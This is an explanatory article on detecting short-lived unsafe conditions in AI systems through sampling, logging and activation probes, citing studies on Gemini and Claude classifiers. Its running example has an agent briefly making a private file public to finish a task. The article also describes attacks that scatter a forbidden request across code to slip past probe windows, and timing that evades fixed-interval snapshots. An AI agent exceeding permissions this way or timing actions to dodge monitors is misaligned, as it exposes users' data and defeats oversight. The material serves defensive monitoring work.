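# Detecting brief unsafe conditions in deployed AI systems

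## What is a transient unsafe condition, and how can a monitor miss one?

A transient unsafe condition is an unsafe output or state of a running AI system that begins and ends within the monitoring period. A language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, may write a dangerous sentence in the middle of an otherwise harmless answer. An AI agent, a language model that can call tools such as a browser or file manager, may take a forbidden step in one call and undo it in the next. An automated vehicle may leave its lane for a second and return. Anyone who inspects these systems afterwards will find them behaving normally.

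A runtime monitor is a program that observes a system in operation and judges whether its behaviour is safe. The idea comes from runtime verification, a branch of computer science. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) say that a monitor checks the actual execution for violations of stated properties and notifies another module, which isolates the cause and attempts a recovery. They consider runtime monitoring essential for AI systems because they doubt that anyone will be able to prove such systems unconditionally safe in advance. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) distinguishes online monitoring, done while the system runs, from offline monitoring, done on a stored execution.

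Much of the existing monitoring practice developed around slower problems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies and found that model performance and drift (a gradual shift in the data) receive far more attention than responsible use. The basic monitor it describes collects inputs and predictions and calculates metrics from them. Research on agents has a similar focus. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) mapped 262 papers on validation and counted only 14 on "temporal validity", by which it chiefly means drift as memory, software and workflows change. A weekly metric can track a decline over months but is poorly suited to detecting a condition that lasts less than a minute.

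### A file that is public for 40 seconds

Suppose an agent has to convert a private file to another format. The conversion service cannot open private files, so the agent sets the file to public at 10:14:05. The service fetches the file, and the agent sets it back to private at 10:14:45. The user receives a correct result, but anyone could have read the file during those 40 seconds.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) provides a useful model for such a run. The state is the part of the agent's environment that matters to the safety policy, which here is the file's sharing setting. Each tool call leads from the current state to the next, and the policy allows or blocks each state. In the example, the agent makes five calls: it reads the file, sets it to public, sends the link, sets it back to private, and reports to the user. The states after these calls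 are private, public, public, private, and private, respectively.

An event is one step in the system's run, such as a tool call or a token, and a trace is the sequence of events. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes an event as a single position in the trace together with everything that is true there. While the system is running, a monitor has only a prefix, which is the trace so far. An episode is one occurrence of an unsafe condition, from start to end. In the example, the episode starts with the second call and ends with the fourth.

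Whether the system returns to its normal state depends on what the designer includes in that state. *SafetyDrift* (2026) defines an agent's safety state cumulatively, by which data the agent has accessed, which capabilities it has used and whether its actions are reversible. If the state in the example had a field for "this file has been public", the fourth call would restore the sharing setting but leave that field unchanged. A test that checked only the final sharing setting would pass the run. Mirto and colleagues argue for evidence about whole trajectories instead.

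### Brief and rare

An unsafe condition is brief if it lasts for a short part of a run, and rare if it occurs in few runs. Brief and rare conditions are easy to confuse, but they require different remedies.

Suppose a company's agent makes 10,000 hour-long runs a day. If the agent uses the public-file trick in every run, the condition is brief but common. An engineer who reads one complete trace will find it, but a check of the sharing setting at the end of each run will miss it in all 10,000. If instead the agent leaves a file public throughout just one of those runs, the end-of-run check will catch it, but an engineer who reads 100 randomly chosen traces has only a 1% chance of seeing it.

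So detecting a brief condition requires observing each run more closely, while detecting a rare one requires observing more runs. Extending the end-of-run check to another million runs would still miss the 40 seconds. If a condition is both brief and rare, detecting it requires monitoring every event in every run, which becomes expensive.

### When the condition ends and the harm does not

A stranger who copied the file at 10:14:30 still has it at 10:15. The best measurements of how quickly this can happen concern passwords and access keys that programmers publish by mistake. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, for nearly six months in 2017 and 2018. Their method could discover 99% of newly committed files containing secrets in real time. A blog summary of the study with the same title (2019) gives a median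 discovery time of 20 seconds, with a range from half a second to over four minutes. At least half of those secrets could therefore be discovered well within 40 seconds.

These figures are old and describe a site with a public search interface. A file behind a link that nobody can guess is harder to find. Still, the figures show that 40 seconds can be long enough for an exposure, even if no person happens to be looking.

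Deletion does not undo such a leak. GitHub's *Secret leakage risks* warns that a secret deleted from the current code stays in the version history, so the owner must revoke and replace it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of add-on packages for agents, followed 107 repositories whose owners had removed leaked credentials and found the same credentials in over 50 independent copies. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot* reports that the security company Lasso could still reach more than 20,000 repositories through Microsoft's AI assistant after their owners had made them private.

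The agent's correction at 10:14:45 ends the episode, but it should not cancel the monitor's alarm, because somebody still has to find out who opened the file and replace any password in it.

### Four approaches and three measures

Sampling means checking only at certain times or checking only some of the traffic. For example, a monitor might check the sharing setting once an hour, or check one run in a hundred.

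Logging means storing events for later examination. If the log contains every relevant event, a late check can still find an unsafe condition that has already ended.

Continuous checking means judging every event or token as it occurs. In the example, the monitor's verdict would change to unsafe at 10:14:05 and back to safe at 10:14:45, so an operator who looks at the status display at 10:15 would see nothing wrong.

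First-occurrence detection raises an alarm at the first event that breaches a condition, then latches the alarm, meaning that it keeps the alarm raised. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies the idea to tool calls, with a monitor that returns "block" as soon as the trace breaks a rule in a way that no later event can undo. The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* suspends each call before it runs, works out the state that would follow and lets the call proceed only if the policy allows that state. With such a monitor and a suitable policy, the file would never become public.

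Three measures are useful for comparing these approaches. Overhead includes computing, storage, the time of the people who read the alarms, and any disturbance to the system itself, which Rueß and Burton regard as the main difficulty in deploying monitors. Detection delay is the time from the start of an episode to the alarm. Coverage is the share of episodes that the monitor has a chance to observe. Delay and coverage should be considered together, because average delay includes only detected episodes and can make a monitor with poor coverage look fast.

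### Snapshot, complete record and average

A snapshot records the system's state at one instant and carries no information about the time between snapshots. Hourly snapshots at 10:00 and 11:00 both show the file as "private", as they would on a day when the agent never touched the setting. No later analysis of these snapshots can tell the two days apart.

Bollig formalizes this. In one of his example systems, an error occurs at a single step, but everything an observer can see, then and afterwards, is the same as in an error-free run. He shows that no observer can ever know of that error. In another system, a visible sign always follows the error, though possibly after an arbitrarily long delay, so an observer eventually learns of it. A monitor can therefore still detect an unsafe condition after it has ended, provided the condition left some trace in the observations.

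AWS Config, Amazon's service for tracking the settings of cloud resources, can miss a brief unsafe condition when it is set to record daily, because daily recording produces only a series of snapshots. AWS's *Recording Frequency* explains that a customer using this option receives the most recent state over the last 24 hours, and only if it differs from the previous item. Under that rule, a resource that was open to the public for 40 seconds and then closed again would produce no entry. Continuous recording captures changes as they occur, so both the opening and the closing should appear. AWS recommends the daily option for its lower cost and fewer notifications, which are good reasons to use it if the customer only wants to know the current state.

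If the company keeps a complete record and reviews it every night at 02:00, the review will find the change made at 10:14:05 and the reversal made at 10:14:45. Its coverage of such episodes is full, but its detection delay is 15 hours, 45 minutes and 55 seconds. Reviewing every hour would cut the delay to 45 minutes and 55 seconds without changing the coverage. With snapshots, by contrast, the chance of catching the episode at all depends on the interval between snapshots and the length of the episode. GitHub (2026) promotes its monitoring for leaked secrets as faster than a nightly crawler because it works in real time, and notes that such exposures were often discovered only after someone had abused them.

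A complete log has to record more than the agent's actions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded agent runs from existing security benchmarks and found that approvals, timestamps and state transitions were mostly missing. As a result, general rules about the order of events were little more than a list of risky actions, and keyword matching would have reached the same verdicts. In the file example, a log without timestamps would show that the agent made the file public, but not for how long. Without approvals, nobody could tell whether the user had agreed to it.

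An average can also hide a brief unsafe condition. Suppose the monitor tracks the setting continuously and reports the share of the day during which the file was public. For a 40-second exposure, that share is 40 / 86,400, or about 0.05%, which a display with one decimal place shows as 0.0%. Even the exact figure cannot distinguish one exposure of 40 seconds from 40 exposures of one second. Measuring more often does not help, because the information is lost after measurement, when the monitor reduces many observations to one number.

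### "Never" and "less than 1% of the time"

A safety requirement can be that a file is "never public" or that it is "public less than 1% of the time." Let u(t) be 1 while the file is public and 0 otherwise. The first requirement means that u(t) = 0 at every moment, while the second means that the average of u(t) over some period T is below 0.01.

Over a day, the second requirement permits any total under 864 seconds. The 40-second episode passes, and the agent could repeat it 20 times before midnight and still comply. Over the hour from 10:00 to 11:00, the limit is 36 seconds, and the same episode fails. A percentage therefore means little until someone specifies the period. The "never" requirement doesn't need a specified period, and the run fails it at 10:14:05.

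A monitor for "never" needs only one bit of memory, because the first breach is a violation regardless of what follows. *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) notes that, in general, a finite trace is enough to establish a violation of "nothing bad happens". A monitor for the daily percentage must keep a running total, and it cannot declare a breach before the file has been public for 864 seconds. If the period has no end, no verdict is ever final, because later safe time brings the average down again. Random checks give a fair estimate of a percentage, but a clean set of them cannot establish that no breach occurred.

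"Never" is not always the better requirement. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) write their safety property so that it must hold at every tick of the system clock, but they also observe that machine-learning models seldom exceed 99% accuracy, which means they usually get at least one prediction in 100 wrong. They do not think this makes the systems dangerous, because in their industrial experience designers have removed single points of failure, so one wrong prediction cannot lead directly to a hazard. They worry about an error that persists, because it has time to coincide with another fault.

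Whether a monitor should require that an unsafe condition never occur depends on whether another safeguard would prevent harm if it did. If a private file becomes public, even briefly, nothing else stops a stranger from reading it. A single episode can do all the damage, so "never" is the right requirement. Where an independent safeguard would keep an isolated error from causing harm, a limit on how often or how long the error occurs may work better, and will produce fewer alarms.

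*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots and other physical systems, makes a related distinction between safety preferences, which rank the available behaviours by risk, and safety constraints, which are not negotiable. It also asks operators to specify, for every monitored condition, the signal and how often it updates, the decision rule, the response and its deadline, and who has authority over the event. For the private file, the signal would be the sharing setting, read at every change. The rule would be that the file cannot be made public without the owner's approval, and the response would be to refuse the call and notify the owner. The deadline has to fall before the first stranger opens the file. Nobody knows when that will be, so the only safe choice is to decide before the call takes effect.

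## How do averages hide a short unsafe passage?

A monitor can read whether a file is public or private, but it has to estimate how much a passage would help someone break into a computer network. It usually does this by scoring each token and combining the scores into one number. If it averages the scores, a short unsafe passage in a long text can have almost no effect on the result, much as the 40-second exposure barely changes a daily percentage.

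### Activation probes

For each token a language model processes, each layer produces several thousand numbers, called activations, that represent the token in its context. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the text has a certain property, such as harmful intent. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) describes the typical probe as a logistic regression or a small neural network, trained without changing the language model. Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

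The simplest probe is linear. If x(t) is the list of activations at token t, the score of that token is

s(t) = w · x(t) + b

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training on labelled examples sets both. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns a score into a probability, so a score of 0 corresponds to 50%, +5 to 99.3% and −5 to 0.7%. The monitor raises an alarm when the combined score exceeds a threshold.

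### Twenty tokens in 900,000

Suppose a user submits a prompt of 900,000 tokens. Nearly all of it is harmless program code, but it contains a harmful request 20 tokens long. Suppose also that the probe makes no mistakes: it gives each token of the request +5 and every other token −5. The mean is then

−5 + 10 × 20 / 900,000 ≈ −4.9998

The mean corresponds to a probability of 0.7%, the same as for a prompt with no harmful request. The mean would reach zero only if the request filled half the prompt, or 450,000 tokens.

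Lowering the threshold helps little. In this simplified example, a threshold between −5 and −4.9998 would separate the two prompts, but real scores vary from token to token. If the scores of harmless tokens varied independently with a standard deviation of only 1, the mean of 900,000 of them would have a standard deviation of about 0.001, nearly five times the shift caused by the request. Differences between codebases would add more variation.

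Other rules for combining the scores give very different results for the same prompt:

| Rule | Combined score of a text with n tokens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | [s(1) + s(2) + … + s(n)] / n | −4.9998 |
| Maximum | the largest s(t) | +5 |
| Exponential moving average (EMA) | the largest E(t), where E(0) = 0 and E(t) = α s(t) + (1 − α) E(t − 1) | just under +5 for α = 0.5 |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest R(t), where R(t) = [s(t − w + 1) + … + s(t)] / w | +5 for a window of w = 10 tokens |
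| MultiMax | M(1) + … + M(H), where M(h) is the largest score that head h gives to any token | +5 for one head |

A probe can have several heads, each a scorer with its own weights. With a single head, MultiMax is the maximum score. The EMA gives the newest score a weight of α and reduces the weight of all earlier scores. With α = 0.5, the EMA climbs from −5 to 0, +2.5 and +3.75 over the first three tokens of the request.

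An attention probe also takes an average, but with learned weights. It computes a value v(t) and a relevance q(t) for each token, then averages the values with weights proportional to e^(q(t)). In principle, it can give irrelevant code almost no weight. Suppose harmful tokens have a value of 5 and the others −5, and a probe trained on short prompts weights harmful tokens nine times as heavily. In a prompt of 200 tokens, 20 harmful ones carry half the total weight, and the combined score is 0. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same 20 carry 0.02% of the weight, and the score is −4.998. To carry half the weight in the longer prompt, each harmful token would need about 45,000 times the weight of a harmless one, and training on short prompts does little to push the ratio that high.

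*TRACE* (2026), a method for detecting harmful output, accumulates risk instead of averaging it. Each token has a hazard between 0 and 1, and the risk after t tokens is 1 − [1 − q(1)] × … × [1 − q(t)], where q(t) now stands for the hazard. Later harmless text cannot lower the risk but can raise it. For example, a hazard of one in 100,000 at every token brings the risk above 99.9% by the end of a 900,000-token text.

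### The Gemini experiment

Google DeepMind tested most of these rules in January 2026 in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The probes were meant to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, using activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts (fewer than 10,000 tokens), 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. The researchers left very long prompts out of the standard training set because of the expense. Including them for one probe made training cost 22 times as much.

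For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on a separate set of short prompts. They used the same set to choose the alarm threshold, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

They then applied the probes to far longer prompts. For each harmless prompt, they combined a coding question from user traffic with the contents of several related GitHub repositories. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built long attacks in much the same way, but with a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The test set contained 812 long harmless prompts. After they removed long attacks that overlapped with the training data, 436 remained.

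| Probe | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms, short ordinary traffic | False alarms, long ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Linear, EMA | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Rolling means with attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
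| Attention, long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |

The designs perform similarly on short prompts, where all of them miss between 8% and 14% of attacks and raise few false alarms. Tests on short prompts alone would not have revealed what happens on long ones.

As the arithmetic predicts, the mean and attention probes rarely flag long prompts, so their low false-alarm rates on long traffic are not evidence of accuracy. The mean probe flagged 0.87% of the long attacks and 0.5% of the long harmless prompts. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe triggers too rarely on long contexts, although when they introduce MultiMax they write that it triggers too often. Their explanation that MultiMax prevents dilution by taking a maximum is consistent with their results.

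The 20-head MultiMax probe adds up the highest score from each head. Harmless text cannot lower those maximums, and the probe caught every long attack. But 900,000 harmless tokens also give each head 900,000 chances to produce a stray high score, and the probe raised a false alarm on 82.14% of harmless long prompts. The number of heads matters a great deal, since the 10-head version had a false-alarm rate of 7.76%. Some MultiMax variants also varied widely with the random starting point, so 82.14% is an extreme result for a probe that uses a maximum.

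The rolling-means probe, which the team selected for its further experiments, computes an attention-weighted average within each 10-token window and takes the highest. The weights sum to one within each window, so in a 900,000-token input the other 899,990 tokens cannot dilute a harmful request. Averaging also reduces the influence of a stray high score when its neighbours are low.

These error rates depend on the threshold. In an earlier version of the analysis, the team weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 50 times as heavily as a missed attack, which favours a higher threshold. With this weighting, the mean and attention probes still missed nearly all the long attacks (100% and 92.21%). The 20-head MultiMax probe's false alarm rate fell to 23.40%, still far higher than the other probes' rates. The rolling-means probe missed 9.96% of the long attacks and had a false alarm rate of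 0.37%.

All of this concerns complete prompts. Kramár and colleagues did not investigate whether a probe could flag an answer partway through, so their results show dilution but not how soon a monitor would detect an unsafe passage during generation. Timing matters even for a monitor that uses the mean. Suppose it updates the mean after every token and raises a lasting alarm as soon as the mean exceeds zero. It would catch the 20 harmful tokens if they came at the start of a text, before any safe tokens could dilute them, but it would miss them if 20 or more safe tokens came first.

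### Why Anthropic averages over 16 tokens

In the Gemini study, the rolling-means probe missed 1.73% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.85% of long harmless prompts when the team applied the MultiMax rule at test time. The same kind of maximum did far worse in probes trained without windows, so much of the benefit of a window may come from its effect on training.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses windows in this way. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that scores a conversation at every token while Claude is answering, to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One flag blocks the rest of the answer, so a single stray score could cut off a harmless conversation. During training, they therefore replace each score by the mean of the last 16:

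z(t) = [s(t − 15) + … + s(t)] / 16

Suppose one harmless word scores +20 and the tokens around it score −5. The maximum, +20, would trigger an alarm, but the 16-token mean is −3.4. For an unsafe passage of 16 or more tokens that each score +5, the mean still reaches +5. Averaging this way assumes that harmful content produces consistent evidence over consecutive tokens.

A second problem comes from the labels, and averaging alone would not solve it. A label applies to a whole exchange, even if its first half is harmless. Suppose the same harmless opening occurs in one exchange that turns harmful and in another that does not. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the training error at each position in proportion to e^(z(t)), so that positions with low scores add almost nothing to the total.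 The probe can then treat the opening as harmless without penalty. The same weighting heavily penalises a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange.

They set each probe to refuse 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, then tested both changes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past the safeguards. Each change reduced the number of attacks that got through, and using both reduced it the most. However, the team cut these exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about prompts as long as those in the Gemini experiment.

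In operation, the probe replaces the 16-token mean with an EMA, which stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. The two are similar only if α is small. The scores in an EMA have the same average age as those in a window of w tokens when α = 2 / (w + 1), which is about 0.12 for 16 tokens. With α = 0.5, the equivalent window is just three tokens. In the example of the stray word, an EMA with α = 0.12 rises to about −2, but one with α = 0.5 jumps to +7.5 and triggers an alarm. This may partly explain why the EMA probe in the Gemini study, which used α = 0.5, had so many false alarms on long traffic, though it also differed from the rolling-means probe in other ways, including being trained with a plain mean.

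### When an average works better

The mean is a good choice for some conditions. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations that might lead to significant harm, such as a request for medical advice. They trained probes for the language model Llama-3.3-70B on synthetic texts, most of them about 20 to 200 words long, and tested them on six other datasets with no text longer than 4,000 tokens.

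The attention probe, the mean and a "softmax" probe, which weights each token by its own score, performed best and differed only slightly. Using only the last token gave consistently poor results. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means over 40 tokens came close to the best three only on one set of medical dialogues.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its tokens, because each supplies context, but that a few specific words may be enough in the medical dialogues. The medical test set had only 86 conversations, so this exception is weak evidence for their explanation. Their hand-written tests include a better example of the effect of a single word, a question about someone who used the emergency exit to collect a food delivery. Even the attention probe classified it as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they removed the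 word "emergency". A rule that uses only the highest score would be more vulnerable to errors caused by such words.

Their results are consistent with those from Gemini. In the conversations that McKenzie and colleagues used, the condition extends over much of a short text, so an average loses little information and benefits from the context. In the long Gemini prompts, the harmful request is a tiny fraction of the text, so an average dilutes it. Some dilution occurred even in the high-stakes study, where putting a harmful request inside a harmless one could lower the score. In one example, a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary was followed by a request for instructions for harassing people.

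Other comparisons on short texts have found other methods best. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) used texts of at most 512 tokens and measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The last token gave an AUROC of 0.952, the maximum 0.885 and the mean over all tokens 0.853. Averaging over only the model's response raised the mean's AUROC to 0.932. Even in texts this short, most of the gap between the mean and the last token therefore came from including tokens from the user's prompt that had little to do with what was being detected.

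*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a mean dilutes signals that are active in only a few tokens, while a maximum is more sensitive to outliers. In its tests on environmental, social and governance topics, the last token worked best for the environmental task and the maximum worked best for the other two.

How well a maximum works also depends on what the probe does before taking it. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) studied the detection of hallucinations, or false statements by language models. Taking the maximum directly over raw activations gave worse results than taking the mean in nine of twelve settings. When a small neural network processed each token first, the maximum did better than the mean in all twelve, while the mean's results hardly changed. This suggests that engineers who get poor results with a maximum could try improving the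 token scores before abandoning it.

The choice can differ between features of the text. Spanioli and David build small logical rules from features that are active or inactive at each token. For each feature, their selection procedure can test whether it was active at the last token, anywhere in the text, or at least twice. Across 24 tasks, 61% of the selected features used one of the two whole-text conditions. Requiring two activations, which need not be close together, gives some protection against a single stray token.

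### What a window length assumes

The highest rolling mean equals the maximum score when the window is one token long, and the overall mean when the window is as long as the text. Choosing a length in between means assuming how long an unsafe passage lasts.

Suppose the scores are again +5 inside the unsafe passage and −5 outside, with a threshold of 0. For a passage of k tokens and a window of w tokens, the highest rolling mean is 10k/w − 5 if the passage is shorter than the window, and +5 otherwise. The monitor therefore raises an alarm only if the passage is longer than half the window.

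| Unsafe passage | Window of 10 | Window of 16 | Window of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens, such as a short password | +1.0 | −1.25 | −3.5 |
| 12 tokens, such as a single command | +5.0 | +2.5 | −2.0 |
| 30 tokens, such as two sentences of instructions | +5.0 | +5.0 | +2.5 |

Kramár and colleagues used a 10-token window, Cunningham and colleagues used 16 tokens, and McKenzie and colleagues used 40. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) used the rolling-means rule from the high-stakes study but shortened the window to 16 tokens. A monitor with a 40-token window might detect a long explanation of how to build a weapon but miss a short password in the same answer, even though a stranger needs only the password to gain access.

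A shorter window is more prone to false alarms from single stray scores. If nine tokens in a 10-token window score −5, one score of +45 brings the mean up to zero. In a 40-token window, it would take +195. But longer windows react more slowly. If safe tokens score −5 and unsafe ones +5, and an unsafe passage follows a long safe stretch, a 16-token mean passes zero only at the ninth unsafe token, and a 40-token mean at the twenty-first. A sensible approach is to start with the shortest passage that could do harm, choose a window less than twice that length, and then check on long harmless texts whether the false alarms are tolerable.

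*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a probe that takes a softmax-weighted average of the window scores instead of the highest score, which can reduce the influence of any one window. But the average still covers the whole text, so in a very long prompt the low-scoring windows can outweigh a few high-scoring ones, just as harmless tokens do in the attention probe.

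No window length helps if the harmful material is scattered. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks in which the user hides a forbidden question in a large block of code, with a different word in each of several functions, and asks the model to put the words together. A window over the prompt never contains more than a fragment of the question. They found that these attacks often became detectable only after the model began to respond, because it frequently reassembled the fragments in its answer.

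## How often must a monitor sample?

Choosing a sampling interval, like choosing a window length, requires guessing how long an unsafe condition lasts. A monitor that takes snapshots can be guaranteed to catch every episode only if the minimum length of an episode is known. Otherwise, it has only some chance of catching an episode, and that chance is often very low.

### Snapshots at fixed intervals

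Suppose a monitor reads the file's sharing setting every T seconds, and an episode of length d starts at a random point in that cycle. The wait until the next snapshot is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. The monitor catches the episode if the wait is shorter than d, so

P(catch) = min(1, d / T)

A monitor that takes a snapshot every 30 minutes has a 40 / 1,800, or 2.2%, chance of catching the 40-second exposure. The chance of missing n independent episodes in a row is (1 − d/T)^n, where d is the length of each episode and T is the time between snapshots. This first falls below 5% at n = 134, so if the agent exposes one file a day, the company needs more than four months to have a 95% chance of catching at least one exposure.

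The monitor catches few of the episodes, but it detects those after an average of 20 seconds, because the snapshot falls at a random moment within the 40 seconds. For a file that stays public indefinitely, the same monitor has an average delay of 15 minutes. Judged by delay alone, it would seem to handle brief episodes better than lasting ones.

### Random intervals

A monitor can also check at random moments, at an average rate of r checks per second. The number of checks during an episode then follows a Poisson distribution with mean rd, and the chance of at least one is

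P(catch) = 1 − e^(−rd)

The table compares the two schedules for a 40-second episode.

| Average interval | Checks per day | Fixed intervals | Random intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 48 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 5 minutes | 288 | 13.3% | 12.5% |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 66.7% | 48.7% |
| 40 seconds | 2,160 | 100% | 63.2% |
| 13.3 seconds | 6,480 | 100% | 95.0% |

When checks are scarce, random and evenly spaced schedules perform almost equally well. As checks become more frequent, random checking wastes some of them because they fall too close together, and it never guarantees detection.

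Fixed intervals do worse when the episodes also follow a schedule. Suppose the agent converts a file at 14 and 44 minutes past every hour, and the monitor takes its snapshots on the hour and the half-hour. The monitor will miss every episode for as long as both schedules last. Averaged over all possible offsets between the schedules, the detection rate is still 2.2%, but the monitor now has a 2.2% chance of catching every episode and a 97.8% chance of catching none. Waiting for 134 episodes doesn't help, because the results of the checks are no longer independent. Checks at random times would catch about one episode in 45 whatever the agent's schedule.

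An attacker who knows a fixed schedule can also act just after a snapshot. Checking once at a random moment in each half-hour removes most coincidences of timing, but an attacker who notices an early check knows that there won't be another until the next half-hour begins. If checks are fully random, knowing when the last one happened doesn't help an attacker predict the next.

### Sampling runs instead of moments

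Sampling traffic is a separate decision with a different formula. If a team reviews a random fraction f of all runs, and n of the runs are bad, the chance of reviewing at least one bad run is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 1%, the team needs 299 bad runs for a 95% chance of catching at least one. The formula omits the episode's length because it assumes that a reviewer who opens a run sees everything in it. If each run's record consists only of half-hourly snapshots, the chance of catching a given bad run falls to 1% × 2.2%, or about one in 4,500, and the team needs about 13,500 bad runs.

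The formula also assumes that the sampler chooses each run independently. If it instead selects 1% of customers and reviews all their runs, it has a 1% chance, rather than 95%, of detecting a single customer whose agent misbehaves 300 times.

Commercial tools often combine sampling rules. According to *Software Runtime Monitoring with Adaptive Sampling Rate* (Mertz and Nunes, 2023), AWS X-Ray, Amazon's request-tracing service, records the first request in each second and 5% of the rest by default. At 100 requests a second, it records about six. On a quiet service it may record every request, but an unsafe request that always follows another within the same second still has only a 5% chance of being recorded.

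### The longest safe period for a known program

For some programs, an engineer can calculate how short an episode can be. In *Time-triggered Runtime Verification*, Bonakdarpour, Navabpour and Fischmeister note that if a monitor runs at every change in a program, a burst of changes can suddenly add work and make a real-time system miss a deadline. They propose a monitor that wakes at fixed intervals instead, and calculate the longest interval at which it still observes every change.

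The calculation uses the program's control-flow graph, a map of which step can follow which. Consider an ordinary script, with no AI in it, that does the file conversion from the earlier example:

| Step | Shortest time | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A. Read the next file | 2 s | B |
| B. Make the file public | 1 s | C or D |
| C. Convert a large file | 12 s | E |
| D. Convert a small file | 3 s | E |
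| E. Make the file private | 1 s | F |
| F. Report and wait | 5 s | A |

Only B and E change the sharing setting, so the engineer removes the other steps and adds up the times along each path. From B to E, the path through C takes at least 1 + 12 = 13 seconds and the path through D takes at least 1 + 3 = 4 seconds, so the minimum is 4 seconds. The path from E back to B takes at least 1 + 5 + 2 = 8 seconds. The longest safe sampling period is the smaller of the two minimums, 4 seconds.

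The time between exposures matters as well as their length. If the file could be private for only two seconds, a monitor sampling every four seconds might read "public" twice in a row and mistake two exposures for one. *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (Furia and Rossi, 2009) states the general requirement that every stretch in which nothing changes must last at least some fixed time δ. A condition that holds only at an isolated instant violates this requirement however small δ is.

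Using the shortest times makes the result conservative. If the script runs more slowly, the monitor only takes some redundant samples. It can still check rules about the order of events, such as "never public before the owner approves". It cannot check a rule about the very next step, because the samples don't show how many steps the script has taken between them. The monitor must also finish each check before the next one is due.

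### Longer periods through buffering

The sampling period can be longer if the program logs its changes. Suppose the script records the old and new settings in a small buffer whenever it makes a file private again, and the monitor reads the buffer each time it wakes. E no longer needs its own sample, and the shortest path from one B to the next is 4 + 8 = 12 seconds, which triples the period. The buffer takes a little memory, and detection is slower, since the monitor may now detect an exposure up to 12 seconds late.

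The engineer cannot buffer B as well. The script is a loop that may repeat any number of times between two samples, so the changes could overflow any fixed-size buffer.

In a larger program, the engineer wants to buffer as few changes as possible for a given sampling period. Bonakdarpour and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Their proof uses the vertex cover problem, which is to choose the fewest points in a network of points and lines such that every line touches at least one chosen point. Suppose each point is a state change and each line is a path that takes one second. With a sampling period of two seconds, every line is too short, and the only way to remove a line is to buffer the change at one of its ends. The smallest set of buffered changes is therefore the smallest vertex cover, so a fast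 general method for the monitoring problem would also solve vertex cover quickly.

Loops were a bigger practical problem than solving the optimisation, which took a standard program an average of 56 seconds for each of the small real-time programs in the experiments. Most of the changes in these programs occurred inside loops, so buffering alone lengthened the sampling period very little. The researchers therefore ran the programs to estimate how many times each loop repeats, and sized the buffers accordingly. That weakens the guarantee, because an unusual input could make a loop repeat more times than it did in the test runs.

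In the same tests, a matrix-inversion program monitored without buffers was sampled 209,213 times when nothing had changed, and took 1.33 times as long as with a monitor that ran at every change. With buffers, the researchers could sample 50 or 100 times less often. A signal-processing program needed only 636 bytes of memory for a sampling period 100 times longer, and its running time fell by 57%. Three programs ran faster than with a monitor that ran at every change. Others were still slower because the monitor also had to read the buffer.

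With a buffer, the monitor in effect reads a complete record at intervals, so a longer interval adds delay but costs no coverage.

### Warning levels in vehicles

In physical systems, the laws of motion limit what can happen between two samples. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) studies vehicles with two controllers: a complex one, often based on machine learning, and a simple one that engineers trust. A decision module assesses the risk at a fixed interval and switches to the trusted controller when the risk rises. The four risk levels are safer, safe, unsafe and bad. "Bad" might mean that the car can no longer stop far enough before a pedestrian crossing.

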